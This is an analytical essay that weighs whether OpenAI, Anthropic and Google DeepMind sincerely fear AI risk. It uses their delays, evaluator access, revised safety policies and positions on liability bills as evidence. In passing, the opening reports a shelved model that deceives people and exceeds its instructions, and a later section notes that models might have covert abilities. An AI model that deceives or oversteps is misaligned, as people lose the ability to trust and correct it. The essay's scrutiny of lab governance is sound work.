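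A purely commercial company might well have shelved the same model. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and business customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI was also heading for a share sale, months after an embarrassing breach. But deception is not among the three areas covered by the 2025 Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI seems to have held the model to a standard that its published framework did not require, which is some evidence against a purely commercial motive.

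Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety-related work.

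The delay could cost far more than the Pentagon contract, but nobody can say how much. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $7.8 billion every six weeks. Its current models stay on sale, so the delay costs it the extra sales a better model would have brought. If that model had raised sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million. The company was not well placed to absorb this, since it had swung back to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

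The company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is about $7 a share, or more than $100 billion in market value. The delay may not have caused the rise, since share prices move for many reasons and the essay contained other promises and proposals. But if investors reward a delay, R may well exceed C, and an executive with no fear of AI would have had reason to announce one.

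The timing slightly weakens the cynical reading, because Anthropic had finished selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), so the delay could not raise the price of that sale. But staff still held most of their own shares and could not sell the bulk of them until the following spring. A company has a particular reason to look responsible when it or its employees are about to sell shares. The risk warnings in Anthropic's share filing are even weaker evidence of sincerity. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors sue.

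The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and takes extreme risk seriously, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thought this a slight underestimate. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with existing models while the next training run waits.

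Another of Amodei's promises would do more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. If the company kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland's group expected it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*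 (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85.

These estimates measure the delay's effect on the world, not what Anthropic gives up. They also leave out whatever the company achieves in the six weeks, and Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. But they raise the awkward question of why Anthropic wouldn't stop for longer if Amodei thinks, as he wrote, that this is the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

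He answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. A sincere person with those beliefs would slow down only as far as he could without losing his place among the leading developers, which is about as far as a clever cynic would go. The modest delay therefore fits either motive. The argument assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, which its founders have a strong incentive to believe.

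Outsiders also have trouble checking that the delay is real. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

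Google DeepMind's contribution that autumn was to endorse a joint slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei first called for the industry to slow down together, and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, as did the heads of OpenAI and xAI. A lab that endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others slow down too, so the endorsement cannot count as a loss.

### Letting evaluators in

Amodei had also promised in September to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic began in October, announcing on the 15th that six people from METR would have such access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes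 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

Giving outsiders employee-like access costs companies of this size a trivial amount of money, but they lose control over bad news. That loss matters most to a company with something to hide, so granting access is better evidence of honesty than of fear. A lab that thought the danger remote but had described its practices truthfully could grant access at little risk, while a frightened lab with sloppy security might prefer to refuse.

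Anthropic also has commercial reasons to give METR access. The press reported its share filing eleven days after the METR announcement, and investors value independent review. Amodei wants the law to require the same access at every frontier company, so Anthropic's rivals would face any inconvenience it has already accepted. METR had also worked with Anthropic before, when it helped write the RSP. Even so, Anthropic can no longer be sure of controlling what the public hears about it, and a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny could have hired an ordinary consultant.

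### The founders' shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the public offering. This implies a joint stake of $140 billion, of which they would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. In October, at the last private price, the same pledge was worth less than $80 billion (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

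The founders can still revoke their giving pledges. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The company made a firmer commitment through its own Public Benefit Fund, contributing 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, worth roughly $74 billion shortly after the offering.

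If the founders keep their word, the pledge weakens the rival explanation that they talk about danger to get rich. But they would still have a reason to want a high share price, because it would give them more to donate. The pledge also has little to do with fear of AI. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, recalls discussing with Amodei which charities did the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car. The pledge is good evidence that some of the founders wanted to do good in general, long before Anthropic existed.

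The founders have been less willing to give up control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share with no monetary value that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, which limits what the founders can do with those votes. People who feared AI and trusted their own judgement would want to keep that power, but so would people who simply enjoyed having it.

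## Commitments that were broken or rewritten

Each of the three labs has failed to keep a safety promise or replaced one with something weaker. These cases are the strongest evidence against the belief hypothesis, because people who make a promise out of fear should want to keep it while the danger lasts, even when doing so becomes expensive.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. The company warned that such a system could be an existential risk and admitted that it had no way to steer one. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. Keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with less computing power for training models and running products.

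Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never came close to giving its Superalignment team the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team received far less, through the ordinary quarterly budget. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work.

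Insiders have also put the team's share at 1 to 2%. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions in 2024 but has since denied the accusation. The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it at the end. If the 20% was a total, a lab that gave 1% a year for three years would have to give 17% in the fourth, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken its word in May 2024. But the team wanted the processors at once, and it is hard to believe that a company planning to deliver most of them in 2027 would have closed the team in 2024.

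Leike has called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". This is the most direct support so far for the explanation that labs make safety promises to keep frightened staff. A promise of computing power appeals to researchers who fear superintelligence, and the lab spends nothing on it until they ask for the processors. The researchers' fear was real, and OpenAI evidently thought it worth addressing in public. The episode casts doubt on whether the executives shared that fear strongly enough to provide the computing power.

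OpenAI announced no change of plan while the team existed, though its leaders might reply that they had changed their minds about which safety work was useful. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by stressing rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, which was also the approach of the Preparedness Framework. Somebody who fears superintelligence could reasonably prefer that to more theoretical work on systems that do not exist yet. But five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, although another said the team had struggled from the start. If the team's computing power depended on its leader's influence, OpenAI was not allocating it according to the danger.

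OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in February 2026. That is weaker evidence, since the team's job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, and OpenAI had not promised it a set share of resources. An older lapse came in late 2022, when OpenAI's partner Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. No lab had yet published a framework, and because Microsoft ran the test, it reveals little about what OpenAI's founders feared. But it shows how easily a company in a hurry can bypass an internal review, and all three frameworks depend on internal reviews.

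### Google DeepMind's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later, which critics found thin. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. Google described the March version as experimental, although the public could already use it.

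The delay of a few weeks did little damage by itself, but it matters as evidence because the promise was so easy to keep. Google could have finished some paperwork earlier or released the model slightly later and still remained among the leading developers. A lab can defend breaking a promise that would seriously slow it down by arguing that keeping it would have let a more reckless developer take the lead. That defence hardly applies to a late document, so the simplest explanation is that Google put the launch first.

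### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the most demanding promise, and its reversal has received the most attention. The last version of the old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), listed what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the model's weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause training until its security met the standard.

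Anthropic had worked out these steps only for ASL-3. It had promised to specify safeguards for more capable models before training or releasing any model that needed them. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need, at minimum, security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. The board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company had been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it allowed six months instead of three between full assessments of its models. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and later that month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic argued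 that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that very few employees could steal a model. This is reasonable, but a company that made promises because they were easy would also relax a standard shortly before having to meet it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do, not on Anthropic alone. Anthropic argued that if one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the hardest requirements into the second group.

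Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this division.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Apply ASL-3 safeguards, or restrict the model and pause training | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Pursue published safety goals and report on the risk; security against states is a recommendation for the industry |
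| A rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | May lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Board and trust must approve the risk report if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in going ahead |
| Anthropic has such a research model and a clear lead | No separate rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |

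The regular risk reports must cover Anthropic's public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The company has to explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the danger, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it has no duty to do so.

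In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless, but now starts with modest ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund also note that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' answer

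Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that Anthropic would not reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because some companies were close enough behind to treat a pause as an opportunity. He argued that a pause would not have worked as a warning either. A company loses the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous, as Anthropic had found with ASL-3. If it stopped as soon as it entered this period, which he calls the grey zone, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks that governments are more likely to listen to a company that proposes a slowdown while it is winning.

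He also argued that rigid rules had misdirected the company's work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that they would then need to protect the weights against state-backed thieves, and RAND, a research institute, considered the highest level of protection impossible without help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to comply except by stopping, perhaps for years. Staff had worked hard towards ASL-3 because they could picture reaching it, but the next level seemed so remote that they could only try measures unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope. They also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold, because finding otherwise could have badly damaged the company, though Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgements.

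This second argument can also be used against him. If the consequence of admitting danger put pressure on the people measuring that danger, commercial interests were already influencing Anthropic's safety work. The company removed the pressure by removing the consequence. It could instead have let an outside party make the judgement, which it has only partly done.

Karnofsky also admits that he doubted some of the requirements from the start. He did not expect any company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he thought it useful to agree on the goal and "figure something out" later. He would have pushed for something far less ambitious if he had known that people would treat the policy as irrevocable. This makes the 2023 policy weaker evidence of sincerity. Its promise to stop looked like an offer to make a large sacrifice,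 but at least one of its designers never meant it to bind the company in the way readers supposed.

Many readers thought the policy was binding. Critics who discussed it with Anthropic's staff say that employees repeatedly told them it bound the company, and that people chose their careers partly on that basis. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had titled his defence of such policies *RSPs are pauses done right*. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but he points out that the policy always allowed for revision and for careless rivals, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He adds that the company could hardly revise the policy at will, since this revision took him a year.

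The critics have the stronger argument. A rule that a company's leaders can rewrite whenever they disagree with it gives no protection when they want to go ahead, which is the one case it was written for. The exception for careless rivals was also much narrower in 2023 than it later became, so people who relied on the original text had good reason to think the promise was close to unconditional. Whether Anthropic was right to abandon the promise is a separate question. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to agree with the change, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

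### The clauses about rivals

The idea of an exception for careless rivals is as old as the frameworks. METR suggested in a 2023 post that a developer might continue scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

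Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

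OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remains better protected than the rival. The last condition is the strictest that any of the three labs has set itself. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' less protected models is the hardest to observe from outside, because it is part of the company's ordinary judgement of risk.

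All these clauses measure marginal risk, the danger that one lab adds to what already exists. Suppose the least careful lab's model creates a 5% chance of catastrophe in a given year, and four other labs could each add half a percentage point by releasing a similar model with weakened safeguards. Each of the four can truthfully say that it is adding little, but together they raise the chance to 7%. The old RSP was designed to avoid this by holding Anthropic to an absolute standard, although its exception still allowed the marginal argument.

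The merge-and-assist clause of 2018 could oblige OpenAI to stop competing if a safety-minded rival was ahead. A lab could consistently accept that obligation and still allow itself to carry on against other rivals, but the three frameworks now contain only the permission to carry on.

### Competition or a safer race

The labs' leaders may still worry about catastrophe but, under competitive pressure, no longer let that worry constrain them much. Or they may still believe the risk is extreme, and have concluded that the world is safer if a careful lab keeps competing. In either case, Anthropic would have dropped its promise to stop even if other labs did not, so the February 2026 change doesn't show which explanation is right.

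The readings imply different behavior afterwards. If a lab's leaders stay in the race out of fear, they have reason to be open about the danger and to want rules that bind every competitor, since such rules would make it safe to slow down. They can also be expected to keep promises that are easy to keep, and to agree to wait if nobody is close behind. If they have simply given in to competition, they can be expected to play down the danger, resist rules that would slow them, and drop easy promises along with hard ones.

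OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team fits the view that competition led labs to break their commitments. Executives refused the team's requests for processors, and nobody at the company argued publicly that the world would be safer if the team had fewer. Google's late report also fits this view, because the promise would have taken little effort to keep.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. The company announced its change openly and gave unflattering reasons for it. Karnofsky wrote that "We can't leave this up to the companies", which seems a strange choice if the aim was to reassure regulators. But the new duty to admit danger has hardly been tested, because the company still judges the risk to be low. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the expected harm from known misalignment as low, and severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice as very unlikely. It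 also warned that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believed. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people as much as a pause would.

The safer-race reading predicts Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead, because the argument for continuing depends on someone reckless being close behind. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, often without knowing much about its rivals' unreleased models. Karnofsky himself thinks the commitments about competitors have little effect either way. Amodei has also argued that the "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, so he has a reason to keep going whether Anthropic is ahead or behind.

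Anthropic has kept some promises that put little burden on it and has not made others. One of its new safety goals was to build an automated system that could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic grades its own progress, though, and nothing in the policy would have forced it to stop work if it had failed. Williams and Freund suggested other promises that would have been little burden, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain ability. The need to keep up with rivals does not easily explain why Anthropic left these out, but Karnofsky's general dislike of rigid commitments may.

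Support for binding rules should be the clearest test of sincerity, and Anthropic's actions fit each reading. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators at AI companies, limit the speed of AI's self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. These rules would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. He also says the company pushed for a stronger version of California's Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed, when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. This is his own account, given in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner.

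Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, who credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Calvin also criticized the rewritten RSP and a separate compliance document that had no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. He noted that after a White House accord on superintelligence, the company had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the rewritten RSP and the compliance document as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the comment better.

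Williams and Freund pointed out the same gap in March, arguing that if the real problem is that no company can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong regulation. Amodei's November proposals partly answer that objection, but they came nine months after the company gave up its promise to stop even if its competitors did not, and he had published only an early outline.

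In the meantime Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily. It postponed a training run in November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both steps count against the view that competition now decides everything at Anthropic, and its overall record fits the safer-race reading somewhat better than the competitive one, whereas OpenAI's handling of the 20% does not. But the safer-race argument requires outsiders to trust the judgement of the people making it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, while the old policy tied a pause to test results and missing safeguards, which outsiders could in principle check.

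## What the labs have said about liability

Critics often complain that the labs worry about disasters that have not happened while avoiding responsibility for injuries their products are already said to cause. If the critics are right, we would expect the labs to be willing to accept liability for catastrophe but not for present harm.

Liability compensates the people a company harmed, while fines for breaking a safety rule go to the state. Press reports sometimes confuse the two, and the labs have been much readier to support fines. Whether a company is liable also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability it pays even if it was careful, and under negligence it pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under recklessness it pays only if it knowingly ignored a serious risk, which is much harder to prove.

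| Lab | Liability for catastrophe | Liability for present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed in 2024 that a developer share liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a disaster; opposed a shield from liability in 2026 | Backed a bill with fines over chatbot risks to children, but no compensation for families |
| OpenAI | Opposed California's bill in 2024; backed a bill containing a shield in April 2026 and disowned the shield in May | Denied in court that it caused a teenager's suicide; supports child-safety rules for chatbots |
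| Google DeepMind | Google objected to California's bill in 2024 | Google denied any role in Character.AI's chatbots, then agreed to settle families' suits |

The last row gives Google's positions because the parent company does the lobbying and answers the lawsuits.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan much like the labs' own frameworks. The early version also let the state sue a developer for large penalties if its plan fell below the required standard, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic (2024) objected to this in a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee. The company would support the bill only if legislators dropped most enforcement before harm occurred and focused on holding companies responsible for actual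 catastrophes.

Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to publish a plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage), the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had helped cause it.

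Courts do not hold the makers of most products liable for criminal misuse. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack that the laptop's manufacturer could not have prevented. Developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. A company that wanted only to avoid paying damages would hardly have volunteered this argument, since a plaintiff could quote it against the company. The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager, because developers can train that behaviour too, but Anthropic limited the duty to catastrophe.

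In return for accepting liability after a disaster, Anthropic also wanted the state to abandon a planned new agency, narrow whistleblower protections, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the disaster gets bigger, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $20 billion contributed to $100 billion of damage, the victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses from it, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to award damages. The labs also largely write the best practices in this field, so a developer with an ordinary plan would have had a good defence.

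People who fear extinction should therefore prefer rules that take effect before a disaster. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which rules would work. Its leaders had spent months on the RSP, yet applying it to the company's first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. This is a reasonable objection to writing detailed rules in 2024, but it does not show that liability would have been an adequate substitute.

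On 21 August, after legislators had adopted many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He listed the link between liability and the quality of a company's plan as one of the main benefits. If the law required only publication, he argued, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He suggested giving companies a firmer incentive through stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. He still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

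In Anthropic's August letter, Amodei called catastrophic risks the most serious risks from AI and the ones the market alone was least likely to address well. If the bill became law, he wanted the state to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and resist using the law's provisions for unrelated goals.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Google objected too. The legislature passed the bill about a week later, and Newsom vetoed it in September. According to a later California Assembly analysis, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a solution informed by evidence about how AI systems were developing.

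Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on published frameworks and fines. Transformer's newsletter issue *SB 53 might actually pass* called it the "watered-down successor" to SB 1047 and described liability for catastrophic harm as the old bill's most controversial provision. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most of the industry stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). The new bill lacked the liability provision that Amodei had praised a year earlier, so catastrophe liability was evidently not a condition of Anthropic's support, though the company may have decided that a weaker law was better than another veto.

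OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to give developers a "safe harbor" from California's rules if they followed federal or international ones. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, called this an attempt at regulatory arbitrage. But OpenAI was seeking relief from regulation, not protection against victims' lawsuits.

### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that offered protection against lawsuits. Until then its approach had mostly been to oppose bills that could have made labs liable, according to a Wired report that Miller (2026) reproduced in *It's just a bill*. Senator Bill Cunningham had filed SB 3444 in February.

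The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a model either helping somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety plan, followed the plan before releasing the model, and published a report on the model at release. It could skip these steps if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated.

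The bill's liability shield would have begun at 100 victims. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, released a model that helped somebody make a nerve agent. Victims' families could still have sued for negligence if the attack killed 99 people and did little property damage, but not if it killed 100. A family suing over a single suicide would have kept all its rights. The bill would therefore have kept liability for present harm unchanged and removed most of it for catastrophe, the reverse of what the labs' critics would predict. A biological attack that killed thousands of people, the scale at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins to apply, would have been far above the shield's threshold.

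*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, arguing for a federal framework rather than a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

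Two lawyers who study liability criticized the approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so protecting everyone who was not reckless set a very low standard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

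PPC Land (2026) compared the bill with American law on nuclear accidents, which imposes strict liability. Nuclear companies pay into insurance pools, which paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Weil argued against copying that system for AI, saying that regulators know reasonably well how to prevent a nuclear disaster but nobody yet has comparable knowledge about AI. He thought that if the state relieved developers of the cost of a disaster without strictly regulating them, it would be giving up on preventing one.

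Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill would have protected a developer with a poor plan, so long as it had followed the plan and not been reckless. Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its 2024 letters, which had asked for the quality of the plan to count.

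OpenAI changed its position within about a month. Transformer obtained written testimony from May in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (*Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as endorsement.

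The text of the bill makes her explanation hard to accept. SB 3444 required a safety plan only from developers that wanted the liability shield, so without the shield the bill contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI's lobbyists may have cared mainly about having one national standard and treated the shield as a detail, but a company whose charter raises concerns about AGI should notice a clause on liability for mass deaths.

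SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing a stronger bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. The law requires the leading labs to publish catastrophic-risk frameworks and pay for annual independent audits of their compliance, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the model shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as a basis for a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

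### Children and chatbots

SB 315 began as SB 3261, which Anthropic supported while OpenAI was backing SB 3444. The text of SB 3261 would not hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, self-harm or severe emotional distress, although Munis reported that it would. Anthropic's support for the bill, as Munis described it, is the main evidence that the company accepts liability for present harm.

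SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, required companies with large chatbots to publish a plan for protecting children. They would have to assess the risk of a chatbot doing something that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe distress. If a chatbot caused a child's death or bodily injury in this way, the company would have to tell the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general could seek up to $50,000 per violation from chatbot providers and up to $1 million per violation from large developers of frontier models.

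A chatbot company that wrote a plan, followed it, published its assessments and reported a death on time would therefore owe nothing under the bill for the death itself. The bill gave families no new claims, though they would keep any they already had. The fines were also tiny compared with the labs' revenue. Anthropic took in an average of $50,000 about every 48 seconds in the first half of 2026.

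Even so, the bill put harm to individual children in the same safety plan as biological weapons, which none of the three labs' frameworks does. Anthropic's support is limited evidence that it will accept public duties about present harm, because the children's provisions applied only to chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Anthropic requires its users to be adults and sells mostly to businesses, so these duties would probably have burdened OpenAI more.

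The version of SB 315 that passed the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, dropped the children's provisions and covers only catastrophic risk. It raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million but gives victims no right to sue over a breach of the act. It also preserves existing rights and remedies, so the victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence. Both labs thus ended up endorsing a bill that neither shields developers from lawsuits nor makes them easier to sue.

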